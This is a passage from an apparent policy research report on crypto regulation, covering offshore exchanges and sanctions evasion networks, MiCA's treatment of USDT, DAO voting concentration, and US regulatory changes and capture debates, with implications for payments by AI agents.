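India shows how quickly users can switch. In 2022 it introduced a 1 per cent tax on crypto transfers, which the exchange usually had to deduct. According to FATF, a significant proportion of trading then moved to unregistered exchanges abroad. India regained some leverage by blocking the websites and apps of several foreign exchanges, including Binance, from January 2024. Binance registered with the Indian authorities later that year and paid a fine of about $2.25 million.

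### Why Binance yielded

Binance started in China in 2017 and left within months, when the government banned crypto exchanges. It went to Japan, then announced a move to Malta, and for years afterwards said it had no headquarters. But the largest share of its customers came from the United States. US law therefore required it to register with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that enforces money-laundering rules, and it had not done so.

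In November 2023 Binance pleaded guilty to breaking money-laundering, licensing and sanctions laws, and agreed to pay about $4.3 billion. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, also pleaded guilty, after flying in from the United Arab Emirates, which has no extradition treaty with the United States. He resigned as chief executive and later served four months in prison. Binance agreed to leave the US market completely and to accept outside monitors for up to five years. It also promised to stop letting brokers open anonymous sub-accounts, which had allowed unlicensed exchanges to operate inside Binance. One of these was Garantex, a Russian exchange already under US sanctions.

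The settlement did little visible damage to Binance's business. Its share of spot trading fell from about 55 per cent to 30 per cent during 2023, but most of the fall came before the plea, after Binance ended free bitcoin trading and two US agencies sued it. In the day after the plea, customers withdrew about $1 billion out of more than $65 billion. In March 2024, with prices rising, Binance's spot trading reached about $1.1 trillion, the most in almost three years.

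OKX, another large exchange, followed a similar course. Its Seychelles company pleaded guilty in February 2025 and agreed to pay more than $504 million. OKX had officially barred Americans, but its staff had advised them on how to get around the ban by giving false information.

Both firms had gone offshore and still gave in, because US customers and access to dollars were worth more to them than avoiding the rules. But it took six years and a criminal case to make Binance comply. Leaving the US market also weakened US leverage over Binance, which no longer has American customers to lose. Binance has run its global platform under licences from Abu Dhabi since January 2026, so the United States now depends more on another government's cooperation.

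### Garantex and its successors

Garantex mostly served Russians and had much less to lose in the United States. Estonia withdrew Garantex's licence in February 2022 and the United States sanctioned the exchange that April, but it kept operating for almost three more years. The Justice Department says Garantex handled at least $96 billion between April 2019 and March 2025, or about $1.3 billion a month.

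In March 2025 the United States, Europol and four European countries seized Garantex's servers and froze over $26 million, according to *Countering the use of crypto-assets to circumvent sanctions against Russia* (2026), an analysis by the Polish research institute PISM. Tether froze about $28 million in USDT at the same time, and Garantex stopped trading.

Garantex already had successors in place. TRM Labs' *Garantex, Grinex, and the A7A5 Token* dates the website of Meer, a related exchange, to 9 December 2024, about when two other parts of the network, Grinex and the stablecoin A7A5, appeared. Grinex, an exchange registered in Kyrgyzstan, took over Garantex's operations. The network used A7A5, which is worth one rouble, to move funds from Garantex to Grinex. A Kyrgyz company, Old Vector, issues A7A5 for A7, a Russian payments firm that the convicted Moldovan fraudster Ilan Shor founded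 with the state-owned bank PSB.

By June 2025 Grinex had handled $9.3 billion in A7A5, as Ayan reported in *Ruble-Backed A7A5 Stablecoin Moves $9.3B on Sanctioned Russian Exchange Successor Grinex*. That is more than $2 billion a month, well above Garantex's average. But most of it came from just 124 wallets, so the total doesn't show that Garantex's ordinary customers had moved to Grinex.

Governments then sanctioned the successors too:

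| Date | Government | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | United States | Grinex, A7 and Old Vector |
| October 2025 | European Union | All transactions in A7A5 |
| April 2026 | European Union | All Russian and Belarusian crypto service providers |
| May 2026 | United Kingdom | The wider A7 network and several exchanges, including HTX |
| October 2026 | United States | The A7 network again, with a proposed ban on transfers involving its shell companies |

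At first, A7A5's issuer adapted to the August 2025 sanctions within days by destroying and reissuing more than 80 per cent of the tokens, according to crypto.news, which cites a Financial Times analysis. Tether uses the same kind of power to take tokens from thieves. The power to freeze or destroy tokens helps a regulator only if the issuer answers to that regulator.

Particle.news' *Elliptic Says Russia-Linked A7A5 Moved $100 Billion as Sanctions Clamp Down* reports that daily turnover later fell from over $1.5 billion to roughly $500 million by January 2026. By July trading was down 96 per cent, according to the Ukrainian news report *Санкційна петля затягнулася* (24 Канал, 2026).

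Other figures seem to contradict the reported collapse in trading. In August the head of PSB put A7A5's total turnover since launch at nearly $140 billion. That is compatible with a collapse, because a running total never goes down, although Staunstrup (2026), in *Rysslands hemliga betalsystem omsätter mer än Swish, trots sanktionerna*, writes that both cannot be right. FinCEN's total is harder to explain. EconoTimes' *Russian Officials Join Supervisory Council of A7 Payment Network* (2026) gives it as at least $179.1 billion up to June 2026. If Elliptic's figure of $100 billion for the first year is right, this would leave almost $80 billion for the next five months or so, when trading was supposedly collapsing. FinCEN probably counts transfers that Elliptic leaves out.

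None of these totals measures trade in goods. About $540 million of A7A5 was in circulation, so a daily turnover of $1.5 billion means that each token changed hands almost three times a day on average.

A7 also pays suppliers through shell companies, which don't need the token. FinCEN traced more than $17 billion through them between January 2025 and June 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Treasury Sanctions A7 Network, a Russian-Tied Shadow Banking Web Used by Iran* (2026). A7 claims a total of $91.5 billion, equal to about 13 per cent of Russia's foreign trade in 2025. The Moscow Times' *Russian Ministers Join Board of Key Trade Payments Firm A7* (2026) reports that three of Russia's most senior officials joined A7's board in October 2026. Few firms that move abroad have a government behind them, so A7 is close to a worst case for regulators.

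US officials have begun to write orders that cover successors in advance. In June FinCEN (2026) proposed adding "successor entity" to its definition of Huione Group, a Cambodian conglomerate that it had already cut off from US finance for laundering money. This saves a regulator from starting again when a firm reopens under a new name, but investigators still have to show that the new firm is a successor.

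### USDT in the European Union

The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets regulation (MiCA) tested whether a large market could make Tether, the biggest stablecoin issuer, change. Since 30 June 2024, only an authorised bank or e-money institution has been allowed to offer a single-currency stablecoin in the EU. The issuer must redeem tokens at face value on demand and keep at least 30 per cent of the reserve in bank deposits, or 60 per cent if regulators class the token as significant. Circle obtained a French licence for USDC. Tether did not seek one for USDT, arguing that such large bank deposits would make its reserve less safe. Circle's trouble with Silicon Valley Bank partly supports that argument.

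MiCA stops regulated firms from offering USDT to Europeans, but it doesn't forbid Europeans to own it. Coinbase removed the token for European customers in December 2024, and Crypto.com followed at the end of January 2025. Kraken and Binance ended spot trading in it by the end of March, the deadline set by the EU's securities regulator. Binance's customers could still hold and withdraw their USDT.

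The main licensed exchanges therefore stopped offering USDT trading in the EU. Nobody knows how much USDT Europeans still hold, because the ledger doesn't record where an address's owner lives. Someone who withdrew USDT to a private wallet could keep trading it on a DeFi exchange, since MiCA exempts fully decentralised services.

Outside the EU, USDT kept growing. Its global supply rose from about $138 billion at the end of 2024 to about $187 billion a year later. USDC grew faster, from about $44 billion to $75 billion, and USDT's share of all stablecoins fell from about 67 to 61 per cent. MiCA may have contributed to this shift, but the figures are global, and the GENIUS Act in the United States probably also helped USDC.

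The EU could keep Tether's token off the exchanges it regulates, but it couldn't make the company change its reserve. Tether gave up the EU market and continued operating elsewhere. However, it does obey US orders, and has launched a separate token to comply with US law.

Huione went further than Tether. After a stablecoin issuer froze more than $29 million in a wallet linked to Huione, the group launched its own dollar token and advertised it as impossible to freeze (FATF, 2026). The new token was meant to remove the technical ability to freeze funds, which an issuer keeps if it only moves to another country.

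### What pulls firms and users back

Tether probably treats the EU and the United States differently because of where its reserve is held. A dollar stablecoin needs safe dollar assets, which are mostly US government debt. Tether held more than $120 billion of this debt at the end of 2025, and its main custodian was the New York firm Cantor Fitzgerald. A US court could order a custodian to freeze the reserve even if Tether were registered elsewhere. A7A5 avoids this risk because its reserve is in roubles at a Russian bank, but its supply is about a three-hundredth of USDT's.

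Access to banks is another constraint. A foreign bank usually makes dollar payments through a correspondent account at a US bank, so a US order to American banks affects dollar transfers that begin and end abroad. On 6 November 2026 FinCEN ordered US financial institutions not to handle any transfer involving MEXC, an exchange incorporated in the Seychelles that processes more than $1 billion a day. *FinCEN Ordered U.S. Financial Institutions to Cut Off MEXC Global* (2026) reports the Treasury's finding that MEXC had facilitated at least $16 billion in transactions linked to sanctions evasion and cybercrime, and had dealt with Grinex as recently as June.

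FinCEN's order against MEXC has not yet taken effect. Newsroom America's *FinCEN Delays MEXC Global Funds Ban to January 9, 2027* (2026) reports that FinCEN delayed the order by 30 days and that it covers successor entities outside the United States. But *MEXC Is Being Cut Off From US Banks* (Stone, 2026) notes that other exchanges were already holding or refusing transfers from MEXC within a week of the announcement.

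Those exchanges may have feared being targeted next. Secondary sanctions make this threat explicit by penalising foreigners who deal with a sanctioned party, even if no American is involved. They can force a foreign exchange to choose between serving one group of customers and keeping access to the dollar system, and most would choose the dollar system.

Users also need deep markets, in which a large sale barely moves the price. *Episode 4* of a podcast by RUSI, a London defence think tank, describes A7A5 as a bridge from roubles into USDT. Tether can freeze the USDT that payers receive. The sanctioned network had escaped US jurisdiction in most respects, but it still relied on Tether, which obeys US orders.

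These forces favour the United States far more than other governments. A regulator in Singapore or Brussels can close its own market to a firm, but it can't threaten the firm's dollar reserve. These forces would weaken if other currencies became as convenient for trade as the dollar.

### How many countries apply the standards

Moving is useful only if lax jurisdictions remain. By April 2026 FATF had rated 149 jurisdictions on whether their laws meet its crypto standards.

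| Rating | April 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 1 | 1 |
| Largely compliant | 40 | 51 |
| Partially compliant | 68 | 64 |
| Non-compliant | 29 | 33 |
| Total rated | 138 | 149 |

Just over a third are therefore compliant or largely compliant. The travel rule is more widespread. Of the 109 jurisdictions that answered the relevant question in 2026, 91 had passed a law to implement it. The share rose from 73 to 83 per cent in a year, partly because fewer jurisdictions answered; the number with a law rose by only six. In 55 of the 91, authorities had not yet issued a finding or taken any action under the rule. These answers are self-reported, and 58 of the 205 jurisdictions in FATF's network did not respond to the survey.

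The gaps are mostly in small markets. FATF lists its members and other places with significant crypto activity, which cover about 97 per cent of the world crypto market. Nearly all of those that permit crypto firms have licensing laws. But an exchange can serve customers worldwide from a small country. Kyrgyzstan, where Grinex registered, is not on the list.

A good FATF rating doesn't guarantee control either. FATF rated the Seychelles largely compliant in 2026, the same year the United States moved to cut off MEXC. The Bahamas, the only fully compliant jurisdiction, was home to FTX when it collapsed in 2022, though FATF's standards concern money laundering, not the safety of customers' deposits.

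Countries can also regulate firms based on where their customers are. In the 2026 survey, 39 of 114 jurisdictions said they required both local firms and certain foreign firms that serve their residents to register. This approach eventually worked for India. Other countries ban crypto firms altogether or in part, and their share of respondents rose from 11 per cent in 2023 to 23 per cent in 2026. FATF warns that bans are hard to enforce, as China found with mining.

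### A race to the bottom, or strict rules for export?

On one view, countries compete for firms by weakening their rules, and strict countries lose business until they weaken theirs too. On the opposite view, large markets spread strict rules to other countries. A firm has to follow a large market's rules to sell there, and may follow them everywhere because one system is cheaper to run than two. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the European version the Brussels effect.

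Written law has become stricter. The number of jurisdictions reporting a travel rule law rose from 35 in 2023 to 91 in 2026, and some countries are modelling their legislation on MiCA. A race to the bottom should have produced the opposite, unless governments are adopting rules they don't intend to enforce. That is possible, since 55 jurisdictions have never acted on their travel rule.

Individual firms seem to weigh the cost of complying against any penalties and the profit they would lose by being shut out. The US market and the threat of prosecution outweighed that cost for Binance, but the EU market did not for Tether. Garantex had few customers whom the United States could take away.

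The market will probably split between large firms that follow strict rules and a smaller, more expensive fringe that serves the users those firms refuse. Regulators would keep leverage over most users, but have less over the people most determined to avoid it.

### What this implies for agents' payments

No wallet provider or facilitator is publicly known to have moved abroad to avoid rules on AI agents, so these predictions are inferred from how exchanges and issuers have behaved.

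| Provider | If there is a race to the bottom | If large markets export their rules |
|---|---|---|
| Wallet provider that holds the keys | Operators who want anonymity move to offshore custodians | Big providers identify operators in every country |
| Facilitator | New ones register wherever no licence is needed | Sellers use only facilitators that meet US or EU rules |

The second prediction is more plausible for large wallet providers. Coinbase has a valuable exchange business that depends on licences, so it is unlikely to risk those licences for the small sums it can earn from agents. Building a custodian that people trust with their money is also costly.

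Facilitators are more likely to move. A facilitator needs a server and some ether for gas, and it doesn't hold customers' money. At current volumes, its fees would hardly pay for a licence in one country. Small facilitators would probably ignore strict rules or turn away customers from strict countries. Bitquery could not identify the owner of the largest facilitator on Base, so a regulator can't tell from the ledger whether the business is foreign.

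The EU's 2027 ban on anonymous custodial accounts should provide the first real evidence. If providers begin to identify operators worldwide, large markets are exporting their rules. If they do so only for European customers, the ban has no effect elsewhere. Operators leaving for custodians that don't ask for identification would indicate a race to the bottom.

If a facilitator moved abroad, Circle and Coinbase would still be gatekeepers for an x402 payment on Base. US regulators would lose far more control if sellers began to accept a token whose issuer and reserves were both beyond US reach. A7A5 is such a token, but until sellers can spend it directly on what they need, they will have to exchange it for one that a US order can freeze.

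## Capture of protocols and capture of regulators

A US order can freeze a token only if an official is willing to issue it. The fourth premise is therefore partly political, because firms that dislike a regulator's orders can try to change who issues them. DeFi has a similar problem. Token holders vote on the rules of many programs, and a few large holders may outvote everyone else.

Protocol capture and regulatory capture require different evidence. A DeFi protocol is captured when a few token holders can outvote all the others, which researchers can test by counting votes. A regulator is captured when an industry bends it to the industry's own interest. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a demanding standard for proving this in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). A critic must say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's wishes,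 and show that the industry sought the change and plausibly caused it.

### Who votes in four large protocols

A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a group that runs a program, called a protocol, by voting. Each governance token usually carries one vote. Holders can delegate their votes without giving up the tokens, and most delegates are free to vote as they like.

Compound, a lending program, came close to capture in July 2024. A group called the Golden Boys won a vote, by 682,191 to 633,636, to move about $24 million of the DAO's tokens into a vault it had designed. The group dropped the plan within days in return for a scheme to pay token holders.

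Born, Gati and colleagues, in *Who to regulate?*, a European Central Bank (ECB) working paper from March 2026, tried to find out who has this kind of power. They studied the lenders Aave and MakerDAO (now Sky), the exchange Uniswap, and Ampleforth, whose token supply adjusts automatically to its price. Together these protocols had about 32 per cent of all DeFi deposits. The researchers listed the 100 largest holders of each governance token and up to 20 of its leading voters, in late 2022 and again in May 2023. The figures for late 2022 are:

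| | Aave | Ampleforth | MakerDAO | Uniswap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses with tokens | 122,052 | 25,885 | 87,838 | 324,704 |
| Share of the top 5 holders | 49% | 57% | 36% | 47% |
| Share of the top 100 holders | 86% | 94% | 82% | 85% |
| Tokens delegated | Not available | 5% | 15% | 27% |
| Leading voters' share of delegated votes | Not available | 96% (20 voters) | 66% (10 voters) | 52% (18 voters) |

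The top 100 still had between 83 and 93 per cent in May 2023. But holders rarely or never vote with many of those tokens. Addresses linked to Uniswap itself had 43 per cent of its tokens, and the data can't separate the founders' share from the DAO treasury's. Exchanges had 22 per cent of Aave's tokens, partly on behalf of customers. According to *Slaying the Dragon* (2025), a study of democracy in DAOs, exchanges such as Binance and Coinbase have never voted with the tokens they hold, although they technically could.

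Delegates therefore have more influence than the list of token holders suggests. Uniswap's 18 leading voters had about 109 million votes, while a proposal needed 40 million in favour and a simple majority to pass. Seven of those voters with average voting power could have passed a proposal if nobody else had voted. But the 18 had only 14 per cent of the tokens in circulation, so other holders could have outvoted them by taking part.

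The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) was Uniswap's top voter in both periods. In February 2023 it cast 15 million votes against a plan to launch Uniswap on BNB Chain, but the plan still passed with about two thirds of the vote.

### Voters whom nobody can name

Born and colleagues searched forums, social media and code repositories for the people behind the leading voters. They could not identify 25 of 68 voters (37 per cent) in the first period or 23 of 50 (46 per cent) in the second. They counted a voter as identified if they could assign it to a category, such as "individual" or "university blockchain society". A regulator needs a name and an address to serve papers, so it could have reached even fewer voters from public data.

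They conclude that token holders, developers and exchanges cannot currently serve as entry points for regulation. This is too pessimistic, because regulators can demand records that researchers can't see, and some large voters are well-known companies. In November 2024, a federal judge in California allowed a lawsuit to proceed claiming that a16z and two other investors were general partners in Lido's DAO, which could make them liable for its debts. US regulators also won a default judgment of about $644,000 against Ooki DAO after serving the lawsuit through its online forum and help chat. It is harder, however, to make unknown voters obey such a judgment.

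The ECB data were almost three years old when the paper came out, but newer studies still find high concentration. Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues (2026), in *Systematizing DAO Governance*, examined 52 DAOs on 5 October 2026. In the median DAO, the largest delegate had 42 per cent of the delegated votes, the ten largest had 98 per cent, and two delegates were enough for a majority. In 24 of the 38 DAOs where the delegated votes could meet the quorum (the minimum number of votes that makes a result valid), the largest delegate could meet it alone. In 11 others, the quorum was higher than all the delegated votes combined, so nothing could pass unless more holders took part. Madhwal and colleagues warn that none of this shows that large delegates act together or have captured anything.

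Uniswap is much less concentrated than the median DAO. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) found that it took 16 delegates to hold more than half of Uniswap's delegated votes, compared with 13 at Compound and one at ENS, a naming service for Ethereum addresses. The Uniswap figure is close to the ECB's figure of 18 voters with 52 per cent, although the two studies selected voters differently.

Uniswap's legal position has changed more. In September 2025 its voters approved a proposal from the Uniswap Foundation, a non-profit that supports the protocol, to adopt a Wyoming legal entity called DUNI. The entity can sign contracts and pay taxes, and it shields voters from personal liability. Regulators can now contact a legal entity even if they can't identify everyone who votes.

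### What the votes control

Controlling the votes helps a regulator only if voters can decide something that matters to an agent. Born and colleagues sorted 248 proposals by subject. The largest groups concerned risk settings (28 per cent), such as how much a user may borrow against collateral, and which assets to accept (23 per cent). Such votes can make borrowing more expensive or close a market to everyone, but they don't single out a user.

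Some DAOs could go further. Sky's DAO, for example, could add a freeze function to USDS. But Uniswap's voters can't stop anyone from trading through its main exchange contracts, because nobody can change that code.

Voting is also slow. After Silicon Valley Bank failed, MakerDAO's voters approved and imposed emergency limits within 48 hours. That is fast for a DAO, but the stablecoin issuers acted far faster after the Binance theft. An agent could empty its wallet long before a DAO finished voting.

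### The EU's exemption for fully decentralised services

MiCA, the EU's crypto regulation, does not cover services "provided in a fully decentralized manner without any intermediary". Cerha Hempel's *Testing the Boundaries of MiCA’s DeFi Exemption* quotes these words from recital 22, a part of the preamble that guides courts but is not itself a rule. The law firm explains that MiCA's drafters had identifiable providers in mind.

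Born and colleagues point out that MiCA's exemption for fully decentralised protocols sets no threshold for "fully", and their findings show why this is a problem. A protocol whose votes belong to a few delegates is hard to call fully decentralised, so MiCA should apply to it. But if nobody can name the delegates, there may be no one to license.

Born and colleagues believe most DeFi platforms would fail a strict test of full decentralisation. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence on concentration, because they infer control partly from tokens held in treasuries and exchanges, and many of those tokens aren't used to vote.

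In 2024 the Danish financial regulator proposed a test for whether an activity is decentralised. As Born and colleagues describe it, an activity can count as decentralised if users can't identify a counterparty with whom they could form a contract. This can be because no single entity controls the software, or because those who control it have hidden their identities. Read literally, the test gives people a reason to hide their control. The regulator would also consider how decision-making power is distributed, which should catch the more obvious cases.

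Asking who can change a protocol's code would be more useful than asking who holds its votes, because someone with an upgrade key can carry out a regulator's order, while someone with 5 per cent of the votes usually can't. Malta's regulator has noted that many DeFi protocols keep administrator privileges and upgrade controls, according to Digital Watch's *Malta launches consultation on regulating decentralised finance under MiCA*.

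The European Commission opened a consultation on the question on 20 May 2026 and later extended the deadline from 31 August to 30 September, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission extends deadline for responding to its MiCA review consultation* (2026). Linklaters' *MiCA review asks whether EU’s crypto regime is fit for the future* reports that the Commission asks which factors should decide whether a service qualifies for the exemption, and does not suggest ending it. The Commission's full report is due by 30 June 2027, according to Cahill's *MiCA, The Sequel*.

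Lending vaults are a difficult case because, as CryptoDesk's *MiCA 2.0* (2026) explains, they divide responsibility between code and several participants. In practice, a named company often chooses where a vault may lend, and the EU could license that company. A narrower exemption would have less effect on an agent that trades directly with an unchangeable contract, because the agent bypasses any website that regulators could license.

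### What changed in the United States

In the United States, the government relaxed its treatment of crypto firms soon after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025.

| Date | Change | Official reason |
|---|---|---|
| February to May 2025 | The SEC drops its cases against Coinbase, Kraken and Binance | It wants to reform its approach to crypto |
| April 2025 | The Justice Department disbands its crypto enforcement team | Prosecutors should not act as crypto regulators |
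| April 2025 | Congress repeals a rule that would have made DeFi websites report users' sales to the tax authority | The rule would burden software developers |
| October 2025 | Trump pardons Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao | The previous administration waged a "war on cryptocurrency" |

The SEC said its decision on Coinbase was not based on any view of the merits. The Justice Department told prosecutors to stop pursuing exchanges and mixers for what their users do, and to focus on people who defraud investors or use crypto for crimes such as terrorism and drug trafficking. Zhao had already served his four-month sentence. The White House stressed that prosecutors had not accused him of fraud or named any victims. Binance's guilty plea and penalty still stand.

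Supporters of these changes have a serious argument, because the SEC sued companies for failing to register while refusing to write rules about which tokens counted as securities. In January 2025 a federal appeals court found its explanation for that refusal inadequate. Judges also disagreed about what counted as a security. In July 2023 one New York judge ruled that the crypto company Ripple had not sold securities when it sold tokens on public exchanges, and another judge in the same court rejected that reasoning within weeks. In 2024 a judge in Utah penalised the SEC for misleading the court in a crypto case.

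Letters released by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many US banks, show that in 2022 and 2023 it asked more than 20 of them to pause or not expand crypto activities. The crypto industry saw this as an attempt to cut it off from banking without passing a law. The failures of Silvergate and Signature suggest that the FDIC also had good reason to worry about banks that depended on crypto customers.

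Critics point out that the cases were not hopeless. A judge had ruled in March 2024 that most of the SEC's case against Coinbase could go ahead. In December 2025 The New York Times reported that the SEC had dropped, paused or otherwise eased more than 60 per cent of the crypto cases it inherited, including several against firms with ties to Trump. The newspaper found no sign that Trump had pressed the agency to favour particular firms.

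### Election money and a family stablecoin

Fairshake, a group of political committees funded mainly by Coinbase, Ripple and a16z, spent about $130 million on the 2024 elections and began 2026 with $193 million. It spent about $40 million against Sherrod Brown, the Democratic chair of the Senate Banking Committee, who lost his seat in Ohio. It also spent about $10 million each supporting the Democrats who won Senate seats in Michigan and Arizona. Most of the candidates it backed won, but this is weak evidence of its influence because many of them were likely to win anyway. The spending may also have affected politicians who received no support, since they could see what had happened to Brown.

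The president's family has a direct financial stake in the industry. The family's company, World Liberty Financial, launched the stablecoin USD1 in 2025, and about $4 billion of it was in circulation by August 2026 (Prior, 2026, *World Liberty Financial CEO Zach Witkoff Defends USD1 Stablecoin*). At 4 per cent interest, reserves of that size would earn about $160 million a year, though the family would receive only part of it. A staff report by House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2025) cites a Reuters estimate that the family earned more than $800 million from crypto sales in the first half of 2025.

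Critics link World Liberty's deals to the government's decisions. MGX, an investment firm backed by Abu Dhabi, used USD1 to pay for a $2 billion stake in Binance in 2025, months before Zhao's pardon. *Conflict Coin*, by the campaign group Public Citizen, argues that World Liberty depends heavily on Binance. The crypto entrepreneur Justin Sun had bought $75 million of World Liberty's tokens by the time the SEC asked a court in February 2025 to pause its fraud case against him. House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Professionalized Corruption* (2026) argues that the number of hotel rooms limited what foreign interests could pay Trump in his first term, but that crypto has no such limit and hides who is paying.

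World Liberty's chief executive, Zach Witkoff, denies that USD1 channels money to the family. The White House says that Trump's assets are in a trust managed by his children and that there is no conflict of interest. The congressional reports come from the president's political opponents, and the order of events does not prove a trade of favours. But a conflict of interest exists when an official could gain personally from a decision, even if the official would have decided the same way without the money.

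By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the evidence of regulatory capture is mixed. Policy moved sharply towards what the industry wanted, and the industry spent heavily to bring that about. It is less clear that the old policy served the public, given the courts' criticism of the SEC. The cause of the shift is also uncertain, because many Republicans opposed the SEC's approach before Fairshake existed. Capture plausibly explains the change as a whole, but nobody has shown that it explains each decision.

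Most of the dropped SEC cases were about whether firms had to register, not whether they had to block payments. The government continued to act against payments linked to crime, with the freezes after the Binance theft and the 2026 measures against MEXC, Huione and A7. Zhao's pardon and the instructions to prosecutors are more worrying for the argument about AI agents. His offence was failing to maintain proper anti-money-laundering controls, and a regulator would rely on the same controls to link an agent to its operator.

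### What would survive a change of government

Some of these powers and decisions are much harder to reverse than others.

| Power or decision | What it rests on | Who could reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Issuers' duty to be able to freeze stablecoins | GENIUS Act | Congress |
| Identity checks at exchanges | Money-laundering law and Treasury rules | Congress, and in part the Treasury |
| Sanctions on a named person or firm | A law that lets the president choose targets | The current administration or a later one |
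| Choice of firms to sue or prosecute | Policy of the SEC and Justice Department | Their next leaders |
| Repeal of tax reporting by DeFi websites | Act of Congress | Congress |
| Pardon of Zhao | The Constitution | Nobody |

The duty to freeze is fairly secure, because repealing the GENIUS Act would normally need 60 Senate votes to end debate. The Act passed the Senate 68 to 30, with 18 Democrats in favour. OFAC, by contrast, listed and delisted Tornado Cash within three years without any new law.

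However, the Act guarantees only that issuers can freeze tokens. An administration that did not want to restrict AI agents could leave the law in place and never order a freeze. A hard test would be an order to freeze USD1, World Liberty's stablecoin. World Liberty applied in January 2026 for a bank charter from the OCC, whose head the president can dismiss. The company may need close supervision, since *Trump's crypto company scrambles to save a loan* (White, 2026) reports that in November World Liberty borrowed its own stablecoin to rescue a loan backed by another of its tokens.

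State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also go to court. Oregon's attorney general sued Coinbase in April 2025, less than two months after the SEC dropped its case, and private plaintiffs can ask a court to freeze assets, as in the LIBRA lawsuit. An industry would find it harder to influence all of them than a single agency. These lawsuits are less useful against an AI agent that harms nobody in particular, because someone has to bring the case.

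The SEC agreed not to bring the same claims against Coinbase again, but a later SEC could still sue over new conduct. Crypto firms want a lasting rule, so they have pressed Congress to settle which tokens are securities. The House passed a bill to do so, the CLARITY Act, in July 2025, but CryptoDesk reported that it was still stuck in the Senate in August 2026.

### When governments use chokepoints against lawful users

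A regulator captured by firms will block too little, but a government can also misuse gatekeepers to block too much. In October 2020 the Feminist Coalition, a Nigerian group raising money for protesters against police brutality, lost access to its bank account and switched to bitcoin donations. In November Nigeria's central bank obtained a court order to freeze 20 accounts linked to the protests.

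Canada's case is less clear-cut. In February 2022, truck drivers and others opposed to vaccine rules blocked central Ottawa for weeks. The government used emergency powers that let banks freeze accounts without a court order, and within days banks had frozen about 280 accounts containing roughly C$8 million. Police also sent exchanges a list of crypto addresses. Some of the protesters had broken the law, but a federal court ruled in 2024 that the government had used the emergency powers unlawfully. An appeal court agreed in January 2026, almost four years after the freezes.

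Nunchuk, a company whose wallet software leaves the keys with the user, received a separate order in a lawsuit by Ottawa residents. It replied that it could not freeze anything. Software that protects donors from an unlawful freeze would also prevent a lawful freeze of an AI agent's funds.

Sanctions can affect people whom few would call criminals. Since February 2025 the United States has sanctioned the prosecutor and several judges of the International Criminal Court over cases involving Americans and Israelis. The US government says the court has no authority over either country. One of the judges, Nicolas Guillou of France, says he lost his accounts with American companies and the use of most payment cards. Tether and Circle, which issue dollar stablecoins, block addresses on the same sanctions list, so a judge who turned to their coins could lose access to those too.

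These cases suggest that an order should name its target and its legal ground, and that the target should be able to appeal quickly. The GENIUS Act's definition of a lawful order largely provides for this, although it sets no deadline for the appeal. Informal pressure, such as the FDIC's letters to banks, gives the affected customer nothing to challenge. Tether's voluntary freezes have a similar weakness, because an owner who wants one reversed has to persuade the company or sue it.

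The risk to lawful users would grow if governments made rules for AI agents as a class. An issuer told to block unregistered agents would have to guess which addresses belonged to agents, and would sometimes block people by mistake.

### Rules that only large firms can afford

Strict rules can help the larger firms they restrict, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. Suppose lawyers, audits and monitoring cost a stablecoin issuer $2 million a year and its reserves earn 4 per cent. Circle, with $75 billion of reserves, would spend less than 0.1 per cent of its $3 billion income on compliance. An issuer with $50 million of reserves would spend its entire $2 million income.

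After New York introduced its crypto licence in 2015, several exchanges, including Kraken, stopped serving the state rather than apply for one. South Korea's bank-account rule for exchanges had a similar effect.

Lawmakers can soften this effect. The GENIUS Act lets issuers with up to $10 billion in circulation choose state supervision if the state's rules are similar enough to the federal ones. One aim of the EU's review of MiCA is to find unnecessary administrative burdens, according to *Targeted consultation on the review of Regulation on the market in crypto-assets*, a note by Spain's securities regulator, the CNMV.

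Costly rules have opposite effects on the first and fourth premises. They keep the market in the hands of a few firms, which makes it easier for a regulator to give orders. But a few rich firms can also organise a lobbying campaign more easily than hundreds of small ones can. Fairshake, for example, got most of its money from three firms. A regulator that relies on Coinbase as a gatekeeper therefore has an interest in Coinbase staying large, but also has reason to fear its influence.

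Large firms don't always want the same thing, which limits what any of them can get. Coinbase objected to the Senate's crypto bill in January 2026 partly because it would have restricted the rewards that customers earn on stablecoins. Banks wanted the restriction because they fear losing deposits.
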